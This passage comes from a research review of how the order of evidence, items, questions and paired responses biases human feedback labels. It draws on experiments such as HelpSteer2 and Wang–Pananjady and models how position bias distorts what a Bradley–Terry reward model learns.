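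In both of the team's online studies, with 151 and 116 participants, final estimates for the correct box were higher when most of the beads supporting it came late. The gap shrank towards zero as the supporting beads became more evenly spread. The team also estimated each person's d from the whole series of answers. In the first study, people with a lower d tended to show more recency, with a correlation of −0.60. Some of that correlation arises because both measures come from the same answers, but a single number can still account for much of the variation between people.

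Forgetting the beads can't explain the result, because the screen displayed every bead drawn so far. Ashinoff and colleagues suggest that people have only an imprecise sense of their own earlier belief and sensibly rely on it less. Consistent with this, people whose answers varied more when they saw an identical run of beads also tended to have a lower d. If this explanation is right, recency is a reasonable way to cope with that imprecision. It is still an error in a feedback label, which should reflect the evidence and not how clearly the rater remembers an earlier opinion.

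People seem to distrust their earlier beliefs. Kang, Agranov and colleagues (2026), in *Do Individuals Treat Their Posterior Beliefs as Sufficient Statistics?*, asked participants whether they would rather see their own earlier estimate or the original evidence when new evidence arrived. Most (68%) chose the original evidence, and the preference was stronger among people who had felt less sure of their estimate. However, people who chose to see the evidence again were not much more likely than others to become more accurate by seeing it.

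### How many people show an order effect?

Sarnoff (2025), in *The Structure of Sequential Updating*, gave each participant the same evidence in several orders, which made it possible to tell whether order affects everyone slightly or a few people strongly. A computer chose one of two decks, one mostly blue and the other mostly orange. Participants guessed which deck it had chosen and updated their guess after each of four cards. In the key sequences, the second, third or fourth card pointed to one deck and the remaining three cards pointed to the other.

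When 60% of the cards in each deck were of its main colour, the average final belief in the better-supported deck was about 10 percentage points lower if the conflicting card came last. It made almost no difference whether that card came second or third. The drop came mostly from 14 of the 47 participants, whose belief was 38 points lower when the conflicting card came last. Many of them ended up favouring the wrong deck, even though three of the four cards supported the right one. The other 33 showed no order effect. When the decks were 80% one colour, order affected 11 of 48 people.

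Between a quarter and a third of participants showed order dependence. The sample was small, and the combined figure of 26% has a margin of error of about 9 points either way. Sarnoff also excluded people who often made basic mistakes, such as updating in the wrong direction, so the share could be different among unscreened raters.

The results don't fit steady fading well. With d = 0.9, moving the conflicting card from second to third place should matter nearly as much as moving it from third to fourth. But the first move changed the average by about 1 point and the second by about 10. Sarnoff also doubts that base-rate neglect is important in sequences, because information given to participants as a starting probability didn't lose its influence as more cards arrived. For some people, recency may be an overreaction to a surprise, which the next card largely corrects. A rater who has to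 submit a label right after the surprise doesn't get that correction.

If raters divide in the same way, it matters how their labels are combined. Suppose the last item reverses the label of 30% of raters and the rest answer correctly. Averaging their scores preserves the bias, but voting can reduce it. A majority vote is wrong 22% of the time with three raters and 5% of the time with fifteen. That advantage disappears on close items, where the unaffected raters also disagree.

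### Why first impressions can persist

The standard explanation for primacy is confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new evidence in favour of what one already believes. In a model by the economists Rabin and Schrag, which Benjamin describes, people start with no preference and update correctly, except that they sometimes mistake evidence against their current belief for evidence in its favour.

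Suppose this happens one time in five, and a rater reads one note with a likelihood ratio of 3 and another with a ratio of 1/3. If the favourable note comes first, the rater has an 80% chance of reading the second correctly and returning to even odds, and a 20% chance of taking it as support and ending at 90%. The average final probability is 58%. In the reverse order it is 42%, so the first note has more influence even though the notes are equally strong.

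Pitz, Downing and Reinhold found some direct evidence of such misreading in 1967. After one contrary signal, many participants didn't change their belief, or changed it as though the signal had been favourable. Participants reacted more strongly to confirming evidence in one of the three more recent economics experiments that Benjamin reviews, but not in the other two.

In a 1969 experiment by Pitz, the bias appeared when people gave an estimate after each signal and could see their previous one. It almost vanished when they could not see their previous estimate, or when they answered only at the end. Showing people their previous answer might therefore weaken recency in step-by-step tasks. However, Beach and Wise found in the same year that people's final beliefs were virtually the same whether they answered after each signal or only at the end.

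Distrusting evidence that contradicts one's beliefs is not always a bias, because it can be reasonable to suspect a source that conflicts with a great deal of other evidence. In a 1979 study by Lord, Ross and Lepper, supporters and opponents of capital punishment read the same two conflicting studies of whether it deters crime. Each side found the study it agreed with more convincing, and both reported that their attitudes had become more extreme. But a rater who uses the first of two equally credible notes to discredit the second should also use the second to discredit the first. A Bayesian who is unsure how reliable the sources are does both, and reaches the same judgement whichever note comes first.

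Confirmation bias doesn't have to produce primacy. *Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias* (Allahverdyan and Galstyan, 2014) models a person who ignores opinions very far from their own and averages in closer ones. In this model, confirmation bias is linked to recency. The result is mathematical, not experimental, but it means that recency in raters doesn't rule out confirmation bias.

Base-rate neglect and confirmation bias can also operate together. Benjamin concludes that early signals and the most recent ones both tend to have more influence than those in the middle. The usual experiment compares two opposite orders, so it shows only which end has more influence. If both ends have about the same influence, the experiment finds no order effect, even though the signals in the middle still count for too little.

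### Does reading in sequence make bias unavoidable?

In *Bias by Necessity*, Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026) argue that order effects follow mathematically from processing information in sequence. Their theorems concern language models that read text from left to right. When such a model processes a word, it can use earlier words but not later ones, so the first word can influence the processing of everything that follows. Wu and colleagues conclude that primacy and anchoring are inevitable in these models, and that human working memory faces a similar constraint.

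The first theorem shows only that, for any such model, there is some text whose output changes when the words are rearranged. Wu and colleagues assume that the output depends on position as well as content, so the conclusion is close to the assumption. The rearranged text doesn't have to mean the same thing. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" satisfy the theorem, and a good model ought to treat them differently. The theorem also doesn't specify the direction of the effect, so a model that always favoured the last item would count as having primacy.

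The second theorem, on anchoring, comes with an estimate that a typical model's answer carries at least 3.2 nats (units of information) about the anchor. In the team's tests, each question had only a high anchor and a low one. A choice between two values contains at most 0.69 nats, so the estimate can't be right for those tests.

A third theorem states that removing order bias exactly, by averaging a model's answers over every possible order, takes a number of runs that grows factorially with the number of items. Eight items already have 40,320 orders. Averaging over every order is still feasible in the most common rating task, which compares two responses and so has only two orders.

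The inference from language models to people is even weaker. Sequential processing doesn't require order effects. Someone adding up a column of figures reads them one at a time and gets the same total in any order, and Bayes' rule, which adds log-odds, also gives the same result in any order. Raters can also look back at what they have read, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that human memory differs from a language model's attention in its limits and in how primacy arises. Most of Sarnoff's participants are a direct counterexample, because they saw cards in sequence and showed no order effect.

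Wu and colleagues tested their account on people in two studies. In the first, 289 participants estimated quantities such as the length of the Mississippi. They saw an implausibly high or low number (the anchor) either before or after some background information. The score was the estimate's distance from the anchor divided by the true value's distance from the anchor, so a lower score means stronger anchoring. The average was 0.51 when the anchor came first and 0.68 when it came after the background.

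That is good evidence that an early anchor can have more influence than a late one, but the reported effect size doesn't match the data. Wu and colleagues report 0.52 standard deviations, which is within their predicted range of 0.35 to 0.55. The two groups had standard deviations of 0.20 and 0.23, so a difference of 0.17 between the means comes to about 0.79. The reported test statistic implies about 0.76. Both figures are above the predicted range and the paper's confidence interval, which ends at 0.68. If the means and standard deviations are correct, the effect was larger than Wu and colleagues predicted or reported.

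The prediction depended little on the theorems. Its formula multiplies a quantity from the language-model tests by a scaling constant from earlier research on human anchoring. With the paper's values, the first quantity is about 0.05, so the constant must be roughly 7 to 11 to give the predicted range. Nearly all of the predicted size therefore comes from what psychologists had already observed in people.

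In the second study, which is more relevant to raters, 175 participants made similar estimates while remembering either a two-digit or a six-digit number. The early anchor had a greater advantage when they were remembering six digits. Its advantage was also greater among participants with lower working-memory scores, at 0.61 standard deviations in the lowest third and 0.24 in the highest. An anchor is different from a piece of evidence, so these figures may not apply to arguments or source notes. But they suggest that a rater who has to keep a long set of guidelines in mind is more influenced by whatever appears first.

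## Does the order of items and questions in a rater's queue change the labels?

In most of the experiments described so far, people combined several pieces of evidence into one judgement. A rater working through a queue judges each item separately, and the earlier items usually contain no evidence about the current one. For example, a bad answer about tax law is not evidence about the quality of an answer about houseplants. If reading the first answer changes the label the rater gives the second, the change is usually an error.

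### Drift over a session

Beck and colleagues looked for drift in the tweets that Kern and colleagues had collected for their experiment on task design. The 908 workers, from the crowdsourcing site Prolific, each judged up to 50 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. There were 60 batches of tweets, and about fifteen people worked through each batch in the same random order. Beck and colleagues fitted a linear probability model, which here means a straight line relating a tweet's position to the chance that it gets a label:

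P(label) = a + b × position

With each successive tweet, the probability of a hate speech label fell by 0.057 percentage points (b = −0.00057), and that of an offensive language label by 0.090 points (b = −0.00090). The fiftieth tweet was so about 2.8 points less likely than the first to be labeled hate speech, and 4.5 points less likely to be labeled offensive language. In his dissertation, *Improving Annotation Quality*, Beck (2025) calls the effect small.

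Tiredness could explain the decline if "no" is the easier answer. Learning could also explain it, if workers came to apply the definitions more strictly. Contrast is a third possible explanation, because a tweet may seem mild after forty offensive ones. Beck and colleagues lean towards tiredness or boredom, since the decline didn't vary in any clear way between the five versions of the task. But the evidence for tiredness is mixed. In two versions, workers went through the whole batch for one label and then again for the other. The second pass showed a steep decline for hate speech but almost none for offensive language.

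The decline is also less certain than the reported significance levels imply. The standard errors match those calculated by treating all 44,550 labels as independent. But everyone saw a given tweet at the same position, so if slightly more of the offensive tweets happened to fall early in their batches, all of their labels would bias the slope in the same direction. Judging by how well the labels from different versions agreed, the true standard errors are probably two to three times as large, which would put both slopes near the threshold for statistical significance.

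Thomas, Kazai and colleagues (2022), in *The Crowd is Made of People*, found drift in the opposite direction among trained raters scoring web pages at Microsoft's Bing search engine. Scores, converted to a 0–100 scale, rose by about 1.1 points for each hour of a session. Consecutive scores also became more alike, and raters spent less time on each page. They suggest that a tired rater finds it easier to assume a page is adequate than to check it. The two results are compatible if tired people drift towards whichever answer takes the least effort, which may be "good" for a web page and "no" for a tweet.

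One point in a hundred is enough to matter, because two versions of the search engine usually differ by a few points at most. Time of day had a larger effect, with scores almost 2 points above average at 2 p.m. and far below average between 2 and 6 a.m. A project that collects ratings of one model's answers in the early afternoon and another's before dawn could mistake this effect for a difference in quality.

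### The influence of earlier items

Experiments that deliberately vary the earlier items tend to find larger effects. In *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights*, Eckman, Beck and colleagues (2022) had 1,007 workers label 20 tweets each. Workers found hate speech in 51% of a middle group of tweets when less hateful tweets came first, and in 33% when more hateful ones did. Eckman and colleagues gave no margin of error for this 18-point contrast effect.

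Search researchers have found similar effects when people judge whether documents are relevant to a query. *Impact of Review-Set Selection on Human Assessment for Text Classification* (Roegiest and Cormack, 2016) reports a laboratory study that placed the same documents in different sets. People judged 42% of them relevant when the selection method favoured relevant documents, and 54% when it picked documents at random or chose uncertain cases. Thomas and colleagues describe an experiment by Scholer and others in which the first twenty documents were of high, medium or low quality. People scored the next 28 lower when the first twenty were better, with a net difference of about 0.3 points on a four-point scale.

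Other studies found assimilation. When Shokouhi and colleagues gave raters pairs of documents, those who saw a "perfect" one first were more likely to call the second perfect too. Carterette and Soboroff found that labelling one document relevant raised the chance of the same label for the next by 22% in relative terms. In the Bing data, "perfect" labels were 47% more common than usual in sessions that began with one. (Generous raters will tend to give high labels both first and later, so this association alone doesn't show that the first label influenced the rest.)

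The number of earlier items might explain the disagreement. After twenty good documents, raters may judge the next one against that standard, while after a single document they may mainly start from the score they gave it. But in two of the labelling tasks that Mathur and colleagues analysed, a single previous item made workers less likely to repeat their last answer. In one of these tasks, workers decided which of two events happened first. Among the more accurate workers, the odds of giving a particular answer were about 43% lower if they had just given it than if they had just given the other. A project can't safely assume an effect in either direction without testing its own task.

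The assimilation in the translation scores faded with practice. Among good workers, a previous score one standard deviation higher raised the current score by 0.044 standard deviations in the first third of a batch and by 0.015 in the last third. The effect was much stronger among workers whose scores failed the quality checks, and it didn't fade.

The largest comparison of document orders found a negligible effect on agreement. Sakai, Tao and Zeng (2022), in *Relevance Assessments for Web Search Evaluation*, collected 259,000 labels from 24 students. Each document got four labels from students who saw the list in random order and four from students who first saw the documents that search engines ranked highly. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the two groups scored 0.433 and 0.423.

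But agreement between raters can't reveal a bias they share. Sakai and colleagues also used the labels to rank 36 search systems. The rankings differed considerably more when the labels came from different document orders than when they came from the same order. Students who saw the likely best documents first tended to favour documents that many systems had ranked highly. The order affected which documents got each label, but had little effect on how many did.

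Giving each rater a different random order can lower agreement. The annotators for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* all saw the texts in different orders, which may explain some of the differences between their scores. A quality check based on agreement would therefore make this project look worse than one whose raters all had the same order bias.

### Scoring before seeing the range

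The first items in a queue are a particular problem because the rater doesn't yet know how good or bad the others will be. Sakai and colleagues describe a 1988 experiment in which Eisenberg and Barry asked people to rate 15 document descriptions on a seven-point scale. People avoided very high and very low scores for the early descriptions, apparently to leave room for something more extreme. In 2004, Huang and Wang repeated the experiment with sets of different sizes. They saw no order effect with 5 or 75 documents, and suspected that people judging 75 were too tired to consider them carefully.

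Wang and Pananjady (2022), in *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation*, studied order effects using circles, whose true order by size is known. Workers saw five circles of different sizes, one at a time. They placed each in one of ten bands, from the smallest 10% of the set to the largest 10%, and could not go back. The 240 workers covered all 120 possible orders, with two workers per order, so each circle appeared equally often in each position.

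The average scores of the five circles were closest together when the circles came first and farther apart when they came later. The two smallest circles scored lower the later they appeared, while the largest scored somewhat higher. Larger circles scored higher even when they came first, probably because workers compared them with the screen and with the shapes in the instructions.

In a second experiment, 50 workers rated ten circles, and the last five were the same large ones for everyone. Workers who had started with five small circles gave the last five an average of 8.99 out of 10, while those who had started with the same five large circles gave them 6.78. Most of this gap is legitimate, since the instructions asked for a comparison with the whole set, and correct answers would have averaged 8 and 5.5. The order effect is clearer within the second group, whose average for the same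 five circles fell from 7.94 the first time to 6.78 the second.

The third experiment tested whether scores could reverse the true order of two items. Fifty workers saw circles with size ranks 1, 3, 4, 5 and 2, where 1 is the smallest. The last circle was larger than the first, but 40 workers got this comparison wrong in their scores. Sixteen of those 40 correctly remembered afterwards which circle was larger. Among 50 workers who saw the order 2, 3, 4, 5, 1, only one scored the first and last circles in the wrong order.

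### A model of the scores and a way to correct them

Wang and Pananjady's model gives the item in position t the score

score = r/(t + 1) + noise

where r is the item's rank among the items so far, counting from the worst. The first item always has rank 1 out of 1, so apart from noise it scores 1/2 however good it is. The second scores 1/3 if it is worse than the first and 2/3 if it is better. As the queue grows, the score approaches the item's true percentile.

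A rater who scores this way is reasoning sensibly. If every order is equally likely, r/(t + 1) has the smallest average squared error of any guess the rater could make at that point about the item's place in the full ranking. The difficulty comes from having to commit to a score too early.

A rater who scores each item using only its position and its rank among the items seen so far will get some pairs wrong, even without noise. Consider two orders of four items, 1-3-4-2 and 4-1-2-3, where 1 is the worst and 4 is the best. The first item gets the same score in both orders because the rater has nothing to compare it with. The last item is second-worst in the first order and should score above the first item, while in the second order it is second-best and should score below the first item. To get both right, the rater would have to score a second-best item in fourth place lower than a second-worst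 item in fourth place.

The correction reverses the formula. It multiplies each score by t + 1, rounds to the nearest possible rank, and inserts the item at that place in a growing list. Suppose a rater scores four chatbot answers, A to D, whose true ranks are 1, 3, 4 and 2:

| Answer | Rank so far | Score | Score × (t + 1) | Corrected list, worst to best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 of 1 | 0.50 | 1 | A |
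| B | 2 of 2 | 0.67 | 2 | A, B |
| C | 3 of 3 | 0.75 | 3 | A, B, C |
| D | 2 of 4 | 0.40 | 2 | A, D, B, C |

The raw scores make D the worst answer, because 0.40 is below 0.50. The corrected list puts D above A, which is right.

Noise makes this harder as the queue gets longer. The fourth score gives the right rank if its error is below 0.1, but the 49th score's error must be below 0.01. A five-point rating scale is too coarse for that. Wang and Pananjady prove that when the order is random, the average error in the corrected ranking grows in proportion to the noise, and that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

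Experienced raters already have some idea of the range. The second version of the algorithm therefore treats a rater as having seen n₀ imaginary items beforehand and replaces t + 1 with n₀ + t + 1. The larger n₀ is, the less the algorithm changes the raw ranking.

The correction had mixed results on real scores. It improved the rankings in the third experiment, and in the second when n₀ was 5 or 10, but Wang and Pananjady had designed the sequences in both experiments to provoke errors. With all 120 orders, the raw scores already ranked the circles well and the correction made the rankings worse, especially when n₀ was small. Choosing n₀ is therefore crucial, but difficult when nobody knows the true order.

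The model also leaves out the influence of earlier scores, and it assumes that one true ranking exists. That assumption is reasonable for circles but doubtful for a queue that contains a poem, a tax answer and a piece of code. Wang and Pananjady recommend using the corrected ranking to flag cases for a second look rather than to replace the raw ranking.

### The order of the questions

The order of questions about a single item can also matter. Kern and colleagues built on a 2022 experiment, *Improving Labeling Through Social Science Insights*, which tested several ways of asking about hate speech and offensive language. The last column below follows from the other two because each tweet in that experiment could get only one of the labels.

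| Version | Hate speech | Offensive language | Neither label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both on one screen | 41.3% | 40.0% | 18.7% |
| Hate speech question first | 46.6% | 35.4% | 18.0% |
| Offensive language question first | 39.3% | 33.8% | 26.9% |

Hate speech labels were 7.3 points more common when that question came first. But the last two versions also differed in which answer led to the second question. According to Eckman and colleagues' slides, workers who started with hate speech saw the second question only if they answered "no", while those who started with offensive language saw it only if they answered "yes". A worker in a hurry could therefore skip the second question by answering "yes" to hate speech or "no" to offensive language, whichever came first. The increase in the last column, from 18% to 27%, is what one would expect if some workers did this.

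When Kern and colleagues asked everyone both questions, the gap in hate speech labels shrank to the 1.4 points reported earlier. This experiment used different tweets and allowed both labels at once, so it isn't strictly comparable with the first, but the skipped questions probably account for much of the original gap. Even the smaller gap is uncertain, because they report a test statistic of 5.93 for it, while a 1.4-point difference between two groups of about 9,000 labels gives only about 2 if all the labels are independent.

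Their other versions produced larger differences. Rates were lowest when both labels were on one screen, at 26.8% for hate speech and 51.6% for offensive language. When workers finished the whole batch for one label before starting on the other, they applied each label more often if it came first (33.5% against 31.8% for hate speech, and 59.0% against 54.4% for offensive language). Tiredness in the second pass is a plausible reason.

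Kern and colleagues then trained a separate set of models on the labels from each version. They used BERT, a small language model popular for classifying text, with 2,250 tweets for training and 750 for testing. They repeated each training run ten times and tested the models on labels from all five versions.

The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of a model's success rates on tweets with and without the label, where guessing gives 50%. Models trained on hate speech labels scored 70.4% when the labels came from the version that asked about hate speech first, and 68.1% when they came from the version that asked about it second. The two groups of models were almost equally good at ranking tweets by how likely they were to be hateful, scoring 0.803 and 0.800. This suggests that question order mainly changed how readily a model applied the label to tweets, and had little effect on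 how it ranked them.

The models trained on these two versions also disagreed on some tweets. Their agreement on hate speech was 0.777, where 1 is perfect. Two models trained on the same labels would also disagree somewhat, but Kern and colleagues don't report how much, so it's unclear how much of the disagreement came from the labels. Models did no better on test labels from their own version than on labels from the others, although one would expect them to if each had learned the quirks of its own version.

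### From short texts to long AI answers

Most of this evidence comes from tasks that take seconds. Sakai's students spent about 15 seconds on each document, while a HelpSteer3-Preference task involves far more reading and writing. That extra work may weaken the influence of the previous item. Mathur and colleagues also analysed ratings of news headlines, where workers gave six other ratings between one score for an emotion and the next score for the same emotion. They found no significant effect among good workers, though the dataset was small.

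Comparing two responses should also protect against some of these effects. Suppose a rater would normally give two responses 4 and 3, but has just read an excellent answer to another prompt and gives them 3.5 and 2.5 instead. The rater still prefers the first response, so the comparison label stays the same, but a project that trains on single ratings would use the lowered scores.

Tiredness could be a bigger problem with long answers, because checking them takes more effort. If raters behave like those at Bing, they will increasingly assume an answer is adequate. This would favour fluent answers with errors that only a careful reader would notice. Comparing responses wouldn't remove the bias if only one of them had such an error.

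Question order may also matter more when raters judge AI outputs than when they label tweets. Kern and colleagues cite survey research in which questions about opinions were more sensitive to wording and order than questions about facts. "Which response is more helpful overall?" leaves more room for opinion than "Does this tweet contain offensive language?", but the tweet experiments can't show how much more order would matter.

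The effect on a reward model depends on how the project orders the queue. If the order is random, the influence of earlier items is mostly noise, because a good answer is as likely to follow a bad one as another good one. The influence becomes systematic when the order depends on the content. Beck and colleagues point out that the needs of the model often determine the order, as in active learning, where an algorithm chooses which items people label next. If the algorithm sends the most difficult answers first, raters will judge them while still learning to use the scale, and will judge the easier ones when they are tired.

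## Does it matter which of two responses is shown first, and what does the reward model learn from it?

Nobody appears to have run a large controlled experiment on how much the order of two responses affects human ratings of AI outputs. Such an experiment would show raters some pairs again in the opposite order and others again in the same order, then compare how often their preferences changed. The evidence comes from preference datasets whose creators counted how often raters preferred the response in each position, and from a few smaller checks.

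### How often each place wins

The clearest figures come from *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), the predecessor of NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference. Three to five people compared each pair of responses, again with no option for a tie. Response 2 won 41.6% of the tasks and Response 1 won 36.5%, while in the rest the raters' choices averaged to zero. Response 2 therefore won 53.3% of the 7,118 pairs that had a winner. If the responses were equally good and order made no difference, chance would rarely push that figure above 51.2%.

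The team offers two explanations. Raters may have favoured the response they read last, or stronger models may have written more of the second responses. Raters also scored each response separately, and Response 2 got the higher helpfulness score more often (39.3% of tasks against 33.9%). This could mean that the second responses were better, but order could also have influenced the scores, because raters had both responses in front of them while scoring. Anyone who knows which model wrote each response could check whether the same model won more often when its response was shown second.

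The belief-adjustment model would predict a tilt towards the second response, since raters read two long texts and score them one at a time. *Style Over Substance* (2023), a comparison of 12 models, also found that the order of the answers affected the decisions of both human and AI judges.

*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) reports that people chose the second response almost exactly 50% of the time in a dataset of 27,734 comparisons, but this may not show that they were unbiased. Although the dataset is large enough to reveal even a one-point tilt, the paper's wording suggests that the researchers shuffled the responses before giving them to AI judges. If the people had already chosen by then, the shuffle would produce a 50% share however biased they were.

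*PerSo* (2026) tests how well people and AI models understand persuasion. The correct answer came second in most of the items that people saw, so those who chose the second answer may have done so because it was correct. Feedback Forensics, a public tool, calculates how often the first response in a preference dataset wins. But the first response in the file isn't necessarily the one the rater saw first, and some datasets always list the winner first.

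A response's position can also affect votes for reasons unrelated to quality. For *Copilot Arena*, Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected 11,604 votes from programmers who saw two code suggestions, one above the other. Programmers pressed Tab to accept the top one or Shift+Tab to accept the bottom one, and the median vote took 7 seconds. A programmer in a hurry might take the top suggestion because it needs one key fewer. Chi and colleagues randomized the order to keep any such habit from favouring one model.

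### Showing the same pair both ways round

The closest thing to a large swap experiment on people is a quality check in *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024), a study of 30 models in ten Indian languages. Three people judged each pair of responses on a smartphone, choosing A, B or a tie, and the study took the majority vote. It then repeated 10% of the pairs, nearly 2,000 in all, with the responses swapped. The human judgements were consistent more than 90% of the time on average, and people showed no overall preference for A or B.

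This puts an upper limit on position bias in that project, because order can't have changed more verdicts than changed in total. But majority votes are steadier than individual ones. If three people would each choose the same response 85% of the time, their majority will choose it 94% of the time. The pairs may also have been easy, since the models ranged from GPT-4o to small ones that consistently came last.

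People can be much less consistent when the differences are subtle. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants rejudged 75 of the same comparisons after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. The responses differed in how they used an AI assistant's memory of the user. Participants preferred the same response both times in 68% of cases, plus or minus about 11 points, and slight preferences were less stable than strong ones. So if a swap experiment on this material found that 32% of choices changed, that would not be evidence of position bias.

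The most common way of counting position bias can go wrong for the same reason. *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023) counts a pair as biased when the response in the same position wins in both orders, and uses this measure for a small group of people as well as for AI judges. A rater who has no position bias but tosses a coin every time will choose the first response both times in a quarter of the pairs and the second response both times in another quarter, so half of the pairs will look biased. With a real position bias, one of these patterns would be more common than the other. Each person's score in the human experiment was based on 15 pairs, which is too few to tell a mild bias from coin tossing.

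### Tie-breaking and preference distortion

Position can break ties or distort preferences. In tie-breaking, raters use position only when they have no clear preference, for instance by choosing the first of two equally good answers. This does little harm if the order is random, because raters have to choose between equals somehow. In preference distortion, position overturns a clear preference, so the rater chooses the worse answer and the label is wrong.

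Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025), in *Fragile Preferences*, made this distinction for AI models choosing between CVs or between colours. They classified the models' preferences as robust, fragile or indifferent, and found that order could make a model choose a strictly worse option. Researchers could test people similarly by swapping the order of the answers in pairs that are equally good and in pairs where one answer contains a serious error.

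To see what each explanation predicts, it helps to add position to the standard formula for a reward model, known as the Bradley–Terry model. Let d be the difference in reward between responses A and B, and let b be a bonus for coming first. Then

- P(A preferred) = σ(d + b) when A comes first
- P(A preferred) = σ(d − b) when A comes second

A negative b favours the second response. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses this version to correct AI judges. The idea goes back to Davidson and Beaver (1977).

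With b = 0.4, an answer exactly as good as its rival wins 60% of the time in first place and 40% in second. A clearly better answer, with d = 3, wins 97% of the time in first place and 93% in second. If raters used order only to break ties, it would win about 95% of the time in either place. A fixed bonus and tie-breaking both predict a larger order effect in close comparisons, so finding one does not establish tie-breaking. The two explanations differ on clear pairs, where a project would need several hundred raters per order to detect a gap of 4 points.

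In the HelpSteer2 data, raters slightly preferred Response 2 in 18.5% of tasks and Response 1 in 14.8%. They had a stronger preference for Response 2 in 23.1% and for Response 1 in 21.7%. Response 2 thus won 56% of the slight preferences but only 52% of the stronger ones, which hints that raters tended to pick the second response when the two seemed about equally good. If Response 2 had won more often because stronger models wrote more of the second responses, its lead would probably be at least as large among the stronger preferences, although an uneven mix of models could produce almost any pattern.

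If tie-breaking is the cause, giving slight preferences less weight in training helps. Wang and colleagues tried this for a different reason, to make use of how strongly raters felt. They multiplied the penalty for each wrong prediction by 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". The resulting reward model scored 92.7 on RewardBench, which tests how well a model picks the better of two responses, compared with 91.5 for the model they trained in the usual way.

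### What the reward model learns

Suppose A is moderately better than B, with d = 0.5, and being shown first adds b = 0.4 to a response's score. Without a position effect, A would win 62.2% of comparisons. With it, A wins σ(0.9) = 71.1% when shown first and σ(0.1) = 52.5% when shown second.

If the project randomizes the order, A wins about 61.8% of comparisons overall. A reward model trained without position information learns the score difference that would produce this percentage, ln(0.618/0.382) = 0.48, which is only slightly below the true value of 0.5.

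If A always comes second, the model sees A win 52.5% of the time and infers a difference of 0.1. It has learned the right winner but lost four-fifths of the margin. With b = 0.6 it would infer −0.1 and score the worse response higher. An uneven order does intermediate damage:

| Share of comparisons with A second | A wins | Inferred difference (true value 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 71.1% | 0.90 |
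| 50% | 61.8% | 0.48 |
| 75% | 57.1% | 0.29 |
| 90% | 54.4% | 0.17 |
| 100% | 52.5% | 0.10 |

Cai and colleagues prove that averaging equally over the two orders always pulls the result towards 50% but never changes which response is ahead. The pull gets stronger as the bias, b, grows. With b = 2, A would win 92% of the time in first place and 18% in second, and random order would reduce the inferred difference in scores from 0.5 to 0.21. The pull also varies between pairs, so with three or more responses, there is usually no set of scores that fits the averaged choices exactly. The misfit is slight when b is small.

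Order does far more harm when it depends on where a response came from than when it is random. If one source's responses always come second, the reward model can fit their extra losses only through features of the text. If that source also uses more bullet points than its rival, the reward model may attribute the missing 0.4 to bullet points, and the language model trained on its scores will learn to avoid them. When the order is random, nothing in the text predicts position, so the reward model doesn't learn to penalize any feature of the writing for it.

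This can happen unintentionally. A project might always put the current model's response first and the new model's second, or display each response as soon as it is ready, which would put the faster model's response first. Chi and colleagues had their tool wait until both code suggestions were complete before showing either.

If position explained the whole tilt in HelpSteer2, b would be about −0.13 for evenly matched responses, a third of the size in the example and in the opposite direction. With a true difference of 0.5, random order would then change the estimate by only 0.002, while always putting A second would raise it to 0.63, about a quarter too high.

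Cai and colleagues' tests on real comparisons by AI judges agree with this calculation. When only 5% of the comparisons had their order swapped, a method that ignored order became markedly worse at predicting people's choices, while their method, which estimates b for each judge, remained stable.

Estimating b requires some variation in order. If every comparison puts an old model's response first and a new model's response second, a 52.5% win rate for the new model could mean that it is slightly better (d = 0.1) and position has no effect (b = 0). It could equally mean that the new model is better by a wider margin (d = 0.5) and that going first helps the old one (b = 0.4). More labels in the same order can't distinguish these possibilities. Showing some pairs in both orders can, because position then helps a response in one order and hurts it in the other.

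Cai and colleagues include a position term for every AI judge but not in their formula for human choices, which serve as the standard for correcting the AI judges. Any human position bias would become part of that standard. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes a position term for human raters. Its 12 raters made 18,576 judgements about where in a response an advertisement should go, with the left-right order randomized. The formula also has a term for ties, so raters with no preference didn't have to pick a side.

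### Do the labels record preferences at all?

The calculation assumes that raters have a stable preference, which position then shifts. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many feedback labels don't reflect one. Some are "non-attitudes", answers from people who have no opinion but have to say something. Others are preferences that people construct on the spot from whatever stands out, or mistakes by people who misunderstood the task. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on the political scientist Philip Converse, who reported in 1964 that many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question months apart.

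They think raters probably have a stable preference when one response is clearly better. They are concerned about labels on questions of value, such as whether an answer is harmful, politically neutral or appropriate.

Ghafouri and colleagues first tested PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries talked with language models and rated the responses. *PRISM-X* (2026) explains that each conversation continued with whichever model got the highest rating at the start. An order effect on that first rating could therefore decide which model wrote the rest of the conversation. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for cases where the same person rated nearly identical material twice, and called the ratings inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They found inconsistent ratings in 136 of 683 pairs, or 20%.

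They also report that the median rater was inconsistent 56% of the time, and conclude that inconsistency is routine. That is compatible with the 20% rate across all pairs only if the more inconsistent half of the raters judged no more than about a third of the pairs. Many of those raters must have judged only a few pairs each, which makes their rates unreliable, so the 20% figure is safer to use.

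In 44 of the inconsistent cases, the prompt, response and model were the same both times. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as mistakes and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. These proportions describe only ratings already found to be inconsistent, so they don't mean that 57% of all labels are non-attitudes.

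The second test used PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. 36% of the pairs counted as inconsistent, but in four of the prompt pairs one prompt was meant to be more harmful than the other, so a difference was often correct. In the three pairs that Ghafouri and colleagues considered equivalent, 29% of ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

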